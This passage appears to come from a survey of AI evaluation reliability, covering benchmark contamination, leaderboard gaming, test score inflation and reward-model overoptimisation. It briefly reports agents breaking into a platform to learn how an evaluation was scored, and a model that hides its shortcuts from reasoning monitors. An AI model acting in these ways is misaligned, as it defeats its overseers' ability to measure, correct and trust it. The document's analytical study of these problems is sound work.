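Li and colleagues already use one of these controls in their adaptive test for language models, which picks at random among the five most informative items. They report exposure below 12% and an overlap of 11% to 23%. Their algorithm starts every model on the item with difficulty closest to 0, so the 12% can't be the maximum for a single item. A bigger problem is that their items come from public benchmarks. A model may have been trained on all 5,600 HellaSwag items even if the adaptive test gives it only 41.

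In a human test, the exposure rate is a fair proxy for the risk of a leak, because items leak through test takers' memories. A public benchmark item is exposed to every later model whose developer collects text from the web, even if no model has been tested on it. Private items also leak, though more slowly. When an outside evaluator runs them on a model through its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions.

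A cap for each session also does little to limit total exposure when a developer tests one line of systems repeatedly. If the chatbot company draws 30 random items a month from a private bank of 250, each test exposes only 12% of the bank. After a year the company will have used about 78% of it, and if its test logs end up in training data, the next chatbot will have been trained on those items.

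Scores leak information about the answers even when the questions stay secret. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 secret yes-or-no questions and a leaderboard that returns an exact score for every answer sheet. A developer submits 500 random sheets, reverses all the answers on each sheet that scored below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote of the 500 sheets. The resulting sheet should score about 71% on this benchmark, although the developer knows nothing about the subject and would get about 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack of this kind in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions. An honest developer who tests many checkpoints and keeps the one that scores best is also using scores to fit the benchmark's answers, though less efficiently.

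The Ladder mechanism shows a developer only the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of a set step, and updates it only when a new submission beats the displayed score by more than that step. With a step of 1 percentage point, a first submission that scores 62.3% appears as 62%, and a second that scores 62.7% changes nothing. A third that scores 63.6% appears as 64%, and a fourth that scores 64.4% changes nothing. A step of 5 points would work well against the random answer sheets. If the displayed score were 50%, a random sheet would need more than 55% to change it, which happens less than once in a thousand tries, so the developer would almost never find out which sheets were slightly better than chance. However, the same step would usually hide a real improvement of 3 points too.

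Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a different limit in *The reusable holdout*. The developer has a training set, and the evaluator keeps a hidden set from the same source. When the developer asks how well something works, a mechanism computes the answer on both sets. If the answers roughly agree, it returns the training-set answer, which the developer could have computed alone. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden-set answer with some random noise and counts the query against a budget. The threshold is also noisy, so the developer can't locate it exactly. Only queries that reveal overfitting use up the budget, and when it runs out the evaluator needs a new hidden set.

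A benchmark's maintainers could limit what the system sees by publishing half of the items and hiding the rest. But both halves must be random draws from the same source. If the hidden half were harder, the gap between the two scores would look like overfitting on every query.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, shows what happens without such limits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers could test many private variants there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Votes collected after release would gradually correct this error, but not the advantage of a variant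 that had won because voters liked its style.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. They also trained a model on mixtures with and without Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena prompts graded by an AI judge, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when such data made up 70% of the mixture. The experiment shows how much a developer can gain on this kind of prompt, but it doesn't measure the effect on human users' votes.

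Statisticians call the inflated score of a selected winner the *winner's curse*. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured it for prompts. They used two automatic methods to search for good prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions. The highest of those scores was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a common reference, depending on the subject and the search method.

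The correction, SIREN, freezes the shortlist and splits the evaluation questions in two. It uses scores on one half to set each prompt's weight, then applies those weights to scores on the other half. SIREN repeats this over ten random splits and averages the results, which were within 0.2 points of the reference on average. With random search on the mathematics questions, SIREN matched the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 42 of 44 comparisons, while using the highest score matched it in 21.

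Part of that success comes from the choice of reference, which uses SIREN's own weighting rule. At the setting Zhang and colleagues chose, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%, so the reference lies close to the average prompt on the shortlist. The best prompt may really be better than that average. One of their baselines gives a fairer estimate of the curse. It picks the best prompt on one half of the questions and scores it on the other, again over ten splits. The resulting score was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest score in all four combinations of subject and search method. Even this gap may slightly overstate the curse, because choosing with only half the questions sometimes yields a worse prompt.

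The curse amounted to less than a point here, which hardly matters except between close competitors. It should grow with the number of attempts, as it did in a simulation by Zhang and colleagues. No correction of this kind helps if the evaluation questions were in the model's training data.

### Wrong answers as evidence of exposure

SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from public software projects, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, saying it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the grading tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These faults make each other worse, because a faulty test may fail a model that writes its own correct solution but will pass one that remembers the project's original fix.

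Wrong labels can reveal exposure for the same reason. A model that judges well should usually disagree with a wrong label, so frequent agreement suggests that it learned the labels themselves. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, from May 2026, checked this on the probable labelling errors it had found in benchmarks for reward models and AI judges. One of the six reward models it audited, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with those labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

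The audit offers two explanations. This reward model was trained on 40 million preference pairs from public sources, which may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have adapted their data and choice of model to published benchmarks without training on the items. The answers alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The pattern is less likely to come from a general weakness of reward models for the superficial features that misled the labellers, because the other reward models didn't show it, and this one didn't show it on factual multiple-choice questions.

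In either case, its score overstates how well it judges. On a benchmark of answer pairs with 5% wrong labels, agreement at these rates would put it 2 percentage points ahead of equally good peers, and correcting the labels would put it 2 points behind them.

### A reward model can't stay hidden from its policy

All these methods assume that someone can hide all or most of the evaluator from the graded system, but a reward model used in training has an exposure rate of 100% by design. Rounding the scores or adding noise, as the Ladder and the reusable holdout do, would slow the policy's discovery of the reward model's faults. But training averages out noise, and scores too coarse to reveal those faults would also be too coarse to teach the policy much.

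Rotating reward models helps only if they have different faults. If the company alternates between two, a habit that gains a point from one and loses a point with the other gives the policy no net benefit over time, but a habit that both reward, such as flattery, still raises its score as much as before. Reward models trained on the same preference labels probably share many faults, so switching between them may do little to reduce overoptimisation.

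Secrecy still works for a second evaluator that takes no part in training. The company can use it to choose among checkpoints, and picking the best of 16 reveals at most 4 bits of information, while a training run reveals a huge number of scores. The winning checkpoint then needs a fresh test, because the highest score is likely to be partly luck (the winner's curse). The second evaluator also can't catch a fault it shares with the reward model. If both reward flattery, a policy that learned to flatter in training will score well the first time the second evaluator tests it.

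Keeping an evaluator secret also takes ordinary security, and AI agents as well as people may look for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into an outside platform during a July 2026 evaluation. It reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A company that wants to hide an evaluator from capable agents therefore has to keep it out of their reach while they work, as well as out of their training data.

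## Score inflation under test preparation

A policy in training can learn what its reward model scores highly without seeing the reward model's weights. Similarly, teachers preparing pupils for a state test may never see this year's questions, but after a few years they know which topics come up and what the questions look like, and they can teach accordingly. This can cause *score inflation*, where scores rise more than pupils' learning does.

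In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argued that the usual ways of validating a test are inadequate for judging gains when people are under pressure to raise scores, and they proposed an alternative framework. Koretz and Béguin (2010) restate that framework in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*.

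### Test weights and inference weights

The framework treats a test as a collection of *performance elements*, meaning anything in a test taker's performance that affects the score or matters to the conclusion someone draws from it. Knowing Pythagoras' theorem is an element, and so is being good at multiple-choice questions. The score $\zeta$ can be any function of the elements $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, and the *effective test weight* of an element is the rate at which the score changes when performance on that element alone changes:

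$$\zeta = f(\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i}$$

An element's *inference weight* is its importance to the conclusion. Koretz and Béguin concede that people usually leave inference weights vague and can't readily express them mathematically. Comparing them with test weights is still useful because the two can differ a lot. On one test that Koretz and Béguin mention, coordinate geometry had far more weight than the state's standards warranted because the algebra questions often happened to use it.

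Some elements matter to the conclusion but have no test weight. A broad subject has many of these, even if the test covers every topic in the official standards, because an examiner can ask about most topics in many ways. Other elements have test weight but do not bear on the conclusion. For example, if every graph on a test slopes upwards and crosses the axis above zero, pupils who have practised only with such graphs will do well.

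A test that leaves out most of a subject can still measure knowledge of the whole when little depends on the result, because pupils who are good at the tested part are generally good at the rest. Preparation weakens that correlation. When teachers concentrate on the tested material, pupils can improve at it while staying the same or getting worse at the rest, so a given score corresponds to less knowledge of the subject than before.

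Suppose one could write the inference weights as numbers $w_i$ on the same scale as the test weights, and that both the score and the quality of interest were weighted sums. The inflation would then be

$$\Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{quality} = \sum_i (\lambda_i - w_i)\,\Delta\pi_i$$

The bias comes from large changes in performance on elements whose two weights differ, and preparation tends to produce such changes. If performance on an element hasn't changed, a mismatch in its weights causes no bias.

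### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

*Reallocation* means shifting teaching time and other resources towards the material that a test samples. A teacher might drop a topic that never comes up and spend the time on one that always does. The pupils learn the second topic, and the test measures their knowledge of it correctly. The total score is misleading because it no longer reflects their knowledge of the dropped topic. If that topic doesn't matter to the conclusion drawn from the score, reallocation causes no inflation and may be what the state wanted.

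*Coaching* means teaching details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally have whole-number answers, so the book tells pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who learned only this could answer the test questions but couldn't find the third side of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 2 and 3. Coaching therefore biases the estimate for the element as well as the total.

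The boundary between them is sometimes vague. The same book drills a rule about the sides of a triangle because it often comes up. The rule is real geometry, but Koretz and Béguin count drilling it as coaching too, unless the rule matters more than the many related facts the test could have sampled.

Cheating raises scores without changing what pupils can do. Teachers may help pupils during the test or alter their answer sheets afterwards, as IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* describes.

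### A higher score for an equally good chatbot

The chatbot company can meet the same problem. Suppose that its reward depends on four elements, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the company wants to know how useful the chatbot is to its users. The numbers are invented:

| Element | Test weight | Inference weight | January | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 | 60 |
| Covering everything the user asked | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50 | 70 |
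| Admitting uncertainty | 0 | 0.4 | 60 | 50 |
| Length and formatting | 0.3 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| **Score** | | | **51** | **69** |
| **Usefulness** | | | **58** | **58** |

The score rises by 18 points, but usefulness doesn't change. Twelve of the points come from longer answers with more headings, which is the counterpart of coaching. The other six come from reallocation. Training really did improve coverage, but by sacrificing admissions of uncertainty, which the reward model doesn't score. Those six points would mislead even a company that had removed all the credit for length.

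In January the reward model may have ranked chatbots quite well. If the chatbots that covered the whole question also tended to admit uncertainty, the missing element made little difference to the ranking.

### Evidence from American schools

To measure inflation, researchers usually compare gains on the test that matters with gains on another test of the same subject that nobody prepares for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district published each school's results. It had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's result in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third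 grade and each tenth is a month of school:

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived and had recovered by 1990. On the old test, however, pupils in 1990 scored four months below those of 1986. After Koretz and colleagues adjusted for the new test's more recent norms, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was about six months. The reading results fit the theory less well, because scores on the new test barely recovered and, after the same adjustment, the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990.

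The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as the district's test but used other formats, such as open-ended questions. Because these formats are harder, the researchers used pupils in two other districts to put both tests on one scale. Pupils in the studied district still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading on the researchers' test than on the district's.

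Many people expected teaching to the test to be harmless with KIRIS, Kentucky's state test of the 1990s, because it followed the state's own curriculum standards. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* (1998) examined whether the large gains on KIRIS reflected real learning. It compared them with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and has no consequences for schools. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

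Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that aligning a test closely with the standards isn't enough to protect against score inflation, because teachers may still neglect other material that matters to the conclusion drawn from the scores.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) made the same comparison for Texas, where score gains had become known as the "Texas miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test, TAAS, rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the national gains. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas gained more than the nation on NAEP, but its TAAS gains were again much larger. By 1998 the gap between black and white pupils on TAAS was about half the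 gap on NAEP, which had grown slightly.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on another mathematics test. Among school averages the correlation was 0.02, although the three other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. One explanation is that averaging removes most of the differences between individual pupils, so differences in how schools prepared them count for more. If so, a benchmark could likewise rank one developer's models correctly and still be a poor guide to which developer's models are better. The estimate is rough because it rests on 20 schools, and it is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.46. Klein and colleagues also warn that the schools weren't representative of the state.

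The Chicago study has the strongest design because it tracks scores on the same test before and after the stakes changed. From 1996–97, pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up, and schools with too many low reading scores went on probation. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) compared Chicago's results with its earlier trend and with other Midwestern cities. Relative to those cities, the policy raised mathematics scores by about 0.35 standard deviations and reading scores by about 0.25. Chicago pupils also took a state test that the policy didn't use. Their scores on that test kept rising, but after adjusting for earlier trends, Jacob found no gain relative to pupils in other Illinois cities.

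Pupils took an identical form of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could also compare results on each question. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, which are easy to teach and common on that test, and by 1.7 points on estimation, data interpretation and problem-solving. In reading, gains didn't depend on the type of question, but they were larger near the end of the test. Pupils gained 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and 6.7 on the last fifth, which suggests that they were trying harder for longer. Comparing two total scores can't separate the effect of greater effort on the day from the effects of greater knowledge or coaching.

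### High stakes or lax security

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, rejects the idea that high stakes cause score inflation and blames lax security. In 1987 a West Virginia physician, John Cannell, reported that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above the national average. Schools gave these tests themselves, and teachers could look at the questions beforehand, allow extra time and use the same form year after year. Phelps counts stakes as high only if a law or regulation attaches consequences, such as a diploma or a job, to a score. By that definition all but one of the tests in Cannell's data had low stakes, so high stakes can't have caused the inflation. Nonpartisan Education Review, which published the article, has also published the objection that the tests in Koretz's 1990 study had no stakes.

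This is a fair criticism of the 1991 study's title, since the district's main sanction was bad publicity, but the researchers did check for leaked questions. A few weeks after the district's own testing, they gave some pupils a parallel form of the same test, with different questions of the same kind. If pupils had been drilled on leaked questions, they should have done worse on the parallel form. In samples of about 135 pupils, median results on the two forms were within two percentile points of each other. Practice from the first test could have hidden a small leak, but the check makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation for a 15-point gap on other tests. The pupils seem to have learned something that carried over to new questions in a familiar style, but much less to questions in an unfamiliar style.

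The Texas results can't settle the dispute because TAAS had both higher stakes and weaker security than NAEP. Teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils, whereas trained outsiders gave NAEP.

Chicago is the hardest case for Phelps, because scores jumped when the stakes rose. Cheating increased too, but Jacob cites an estimate that the increase explains only an extremely small part of the gains. Widespread alteration of answer sheets would also not obviously raise computation scores more than estimation scores.

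Phelps is right, however, that inflation doesn't need high stakes. In Italy, local teachers supervise and mark a national test. Pupils in the south outperform those in the north on this test, but not on international ones, and IZA World of Labor links this partly to staff who fail to follow the testing rules. Lax security can inflate scores even when little is at stake, though high stakes can also do so without much cheating. In a 2008 interview with Education Week, Koretz says that test preparation requires a predictable test, meaning that teachers have to know something about its content, format, style or scoring in advance.

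When AI developers are suspicious of a benchmark, they often write new questions to the same specification, which is equivalent to the parallel form in the 1991 study. The new questions can expose a system that has memorised the old ones, but a system that has learned the specification will do equally well on both, and its score may still be much too high.

### Test weights in reward models

In a school, test weights affect pupils only through what teachers decide to do. In reinforcement learning the connection is mechanical. If $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters, training moves them roughly in the direction that raises the score fastest, which by the chain rule is

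$$\frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \phi} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial \phi}$$

An element influences the update more if it has a large test weight or responds strongly to small changes in the parameters. Inference weights don't appear in the formula. Since a policy can learn to write longer answers more easily than correct ones, even a modest test weight on length can produce a large change.

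Unlike schools, developers can measure a reward model's test weights directly, by changing one feature of an answer and scoring both versions. Suppose 100 words of padding that add no information raise an answer's reward by 0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that 62% of labellers would prefer the padded version. If labellers who see such pairs split evenly, the reward model gives padding a weight that their preferences don't support.

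The reward model's weight on length may have been reasonable at first. If longer answers in January's data were usually more complete, the model learned to use length as a sign of completeness. Training then produces answers that are longer but not more complete, and the correlation fails, just as test preparation in schools weakens the correlation between how well students know tested and untested material.

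The inference weight of formatting depends on the conclusion being drawn from the score. In Xu and Wu's comparison, nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's decline on IFBench came from the weight that the strict marking script gives to formatting. That weight is appropriate if a program has to read the output, but not if the score is meant to show whether the model understood the instructions.

A confident tone can cause trouble even when it earns no reward. Readers who rely on an answer need its confidence to fit the evidence, but the judges that Chen, Chen and colleagues tested mostly overlooked changes in that fit. A policy trained against such judges could become overconfident without losing points. If it also had raters who liked confident answers, as the users in OpenAI's sycophancy case seem to have liked agreeable ones, the tone would have a positive test weight as well.

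A developer could also accidentally give weight to the wrong element. Suppose a company wants to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning. Before the penalty, the model takes a shortcut in 30 of 100 tasks and openly discusses 20 of them. Afterwards it openly discusses only 5, a fall of 75%, but still takes shortcuts in 30 tasks.

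In this example, the penalty gives a test weight to mentioning a shortcut, but the goal is to measure whether the model takes one. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would see a large improvement but lose some of the evidence needed to check whether it was real.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers prepare their models for benchmarks to different degrees, and the effect can be large. In the experiment by Singh, Nan and colleagues, adding Arena data to the training mixture roughly doubled a model's win rate on a related benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose removing these differences by preparing every model the same way before comparing them. They fine-tuned 61 open models of at most 14 billion parameters on the training sets of 24 benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. They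 then tested the resulting 1,464 models on the separate test questions.

To see whether this helped, they checked how well different benchmarks agreed about which models were better. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ordered about 88% of model pairs alike on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that had been an outlier, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

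Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to have come from uneven preparation. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that fine-tuning didn't itself create the agreement in rankings, as it might have if some models were simply easier to fine-tune. They measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. For base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, the rankings on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the kind that companies release as chatbots, the average was only 0.51.

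The method suits someone choosing a model to adapt to a new task, because it compares what the models can achieve after equal preparation. It doesn't show how good a model is for people who will use it as it stands, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a complement to ordinary testing. It also requires training data for the benchmark and permission to fine-tune the model, which some commercial providers don't readily give. If one model has memorised the test questions, training every model on a separate set of questions won't remove its advantage.

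Even when equal preparation works, it doesn't change the test weights. In the chatbot example, suppose the company trains January's chatbot until its length and formatting also score 80. Its total rises from 51 to 63, and June's lead shrinks from 18 points to 6. If the training also raises January's coverage to 70, the two chatbots tie at 69. But January's chatbot is still better at admitting uncertainty, so its usefulness is now 62 against 58 for June's. The company can find this out only by testing how well the chatbots admit uncertainty, which its reward model doesn't score, for example with the kind of extra items that Koretz and Béguin propose building into the test.

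## Retraining reward models on the outputs of the system they train

A company that finds its reward model overvaluing long answers will usually retrain it on the policy's latest answers. Those answers contain the padding, so labellers can mark it down. How well this works depends largely on where the labels come from. The most careful experiments use a fixed outside labeller, while several newer methods take labels from the policy or the reward model.

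### Why a fixed reward model stops working

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains for a long time against one reward model. Human labels are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. As a policy trained against a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the gold model rose at first and then fell. This fall is called *overoptimisation*.

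Let $d$ be the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' answers. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. In such answers, length and similar cues may no longer indicate quality. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the decline. If a reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average. Optimisation would then raise average quality by half as much as the reward, but would never lower it.

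Retraining on current answers should fix this second fault. Gao and colleagues worked out the effect of covering the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each:

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

This equals $k \cdot R(d/k)$, so four rounds would allow four times the best gain from one round. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues warn that it must break down after some number of rounds. Retraining also does not reduce the loss from noise, which is part of $\alpha$.

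To compare different reward models, researchers shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged 0. A company could compare its monthly reward models in the same way if it kept the starting policy and scored it and the current policy on the same prompts.

More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a ceiling on the average gain in true quality from $M$ comparisons when the KL divergence is at most $K$:

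$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The true quality of answers has standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.01 and $K$ is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 400,000 raises the ceiling from $3.9\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

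The proof assumes that nobody knows anything about the answers' quality when choosing which pairs to label. Retraining breaks that assumption, because the pairs come from a policy that has already learned from earlier labels. The ceiling therefore doesn't directly apply to retraining, and labeling pairs of fresh answers may help more than collecting the same number of extra comparisons at the start.

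### Four rounds with a fixed labeller

Wolf and colleagues tested the remedy on a 410-million-parameter policy already trained on example answers. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the labeller. The new reward model had 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) and always started from the same checkpoint. The policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps.

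They ran four rounds and repeated almost every design with eight random seeds. The designs differed in what they carried over from earlier rounds:

| What carries over | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a sample of the same size from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, and sampling was only slightly better than using the latest round |
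| Reward models | Latest only; the average or the lowest of all their scores; one model with averaged weights | No combination clearly beat the latest model at 70 million parameters, but the average and lowest scores came close to pooling at 160 million |
| Starting policy | The original; the previous round's; a blend of the two | The original was the most robust, the blend improved steadily but stayed behind, and the previous round's policy did worst |

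After one round, policies that had moved far from the starting policy had negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original still had positive gold scores at the same distances, however the experimenters combined the data. Most designs gained little after the third round. The retrained reward models' scores still differed from the gold model's on answers far from the starting policy's. The difference was clearer in the full distribution of scores than in the averages.

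Pooling seems to have helped mainly by giving the reward model four times as much data. The sample that drew answers from every round but was only as large as the latest round did little better than the latest round alone. This comparison is slightly uneven because the latest-only design had four seeds instead of eight.

The results for the starting policy are harder to reconcile with the formula for $k$ rounds, which assumes that each round continues from the last. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them much. However, these policies had gone well past their peak before each retraining, so shorter rounds might have worked better.

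The labeller in this experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model, never changed, so it would have given the same verdict on the same pair in round four as in round one. The policy influenced which answers the labeller saw but not how it judged them. The same model also did the final evaluation, so a habit that it overvalued would have counted as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name the same gap between labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their own set-up.

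Pooling labels from humans could also cause a problem that this experiment couldn't show. If the labellers' standards change between rounds, the pooled dataset will mix the old standard with the new one, and the reward model will learn something between them.

### A judge that learns inside the loop

In some systems, the judge learns from the policy's outputs without an outside labeller. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) studies such a loop in a world small enough to measure it exactly. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The policy and the judge are small neural networks. The judge starts out partly accurate about true quality, then retrains on the policy's outputs as the policy trains against it.

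In the baseline, the judge updated after every policy update. True quality rose in the first iteration and then almost stopped, while the judge's average score for the policy kept climbing. By the third iteration the policy was producing nearly the same output every time. The table gives the final averages over five seeds, with alignment measured as the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality:

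| Condition | True quality | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Judge frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Several judges, scores averaged | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge periodically reset | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated once per 10 policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, plus correction on a small sample with true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Judge continually corrected towards true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

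The frozen judge kept its original alignment of 0.718, so the baseline judge lost more than a third of its alignment by learning from the policy. But freezing the judge barely improved the policy. A judge can rank most of the 4,096 outputs well and still be wrong about the few at the top, which the policy ends up producing.

Sarr concludes that the judge should change more slowly than the policy, but the evidence is suggestive at best. One of the five baseline seeds ended up much worse than the rest, and averaging several judges removed this outlier without raising the best result. If the other four seeds reached about 1.75, as the averaged judges did, about half the advantage of slower updates came from avoiding one bad run. Sarr also tried several settings for most remedies and reported the best of each, which favours them over the baseline. The extra 0.065 from the small correction is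 the best of six settings, so it could easily be luck.

It is also unclear why slow updates should beat no updates, since neither adds information about true quality. Sarr suggests that a frozen judge can't adapt in ways the policy needs. Alternatively, a changing judge may occasionally push the policy out of a poor solution, as the resets sometimes did.

The result for continual correction is much larger. The method is impractical because the judge has direct access to the true answer, but the result shows that better outputs existed and that the judge's errors kept the policy from finding them.

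The toy world has no prompts or language, and Sarr used only one kind of network and one size of output space. Even the small correction relied on a uniform sample of all possible outputs, which for text would be almost entirely gibberish.

### Treating the newer answer as the better one

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) update a reward model without new human labels. They first train the policy against the current reward model. Then they pair an answer from the policy before this training with one from the policy after it, and label the newer answer as better. They train the reward model on these pairs together with pairs that the original reward model has labelled.

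The labels are right to the extent that training improved the answers, which is what a company would want its evaluator to measure. If January's reward model rewarded flattery, the policy will flatter more after training, and the new pairs will train June's reward model to prefer the more flattering answer. June's reward model then can't serve as evidence that June's chatbot is better than January's, because its training data was built on that assumption.

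Mutual-Taught has two safeguards, and both rely on the reward model being updated. A filter drops a pair of answers if the current reward model scores the older answer much higher than the newer one. The same reward model's scores determine which policy checkpoint to keep. These steps can catch a policy that got worse according to the reward model, but not one that exploited flaws in its scoring.

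The results were still good. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0% after two updates:

| Category | Original | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| Difficult chat | 65.1 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| Average | 84.7 | 85.8 | 87.0 |

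The whole improvement comes from reasoning, since the changes in the other categories cancel out. Shi and colleagues attribute the reasoning gain to the policy's stronger initial performance in that category, which would make it more reliable to label newer outputs as better. When they trained the reward model only on pairs of old and new outputs, it was slightly less accurate than the original.

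The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. A comparison method that never updated its reward model reached 47.2%. GPT-4 judged these answers, so the test cannot reveal faults that GPT-4 shares with the reward model. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimisation may occur if the updates continue indefinitely.

### A reward model that labels its own data

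*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that uses the reward model to label its own training data. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers. The reward model scores each one and also predicts the policy's average score on that prompt. SAVE labels answers that score above the prediction as good and those below it as bad, and discards answers that score too close to it. It then trains the reward model to widen the gap between the scores of the two groups.

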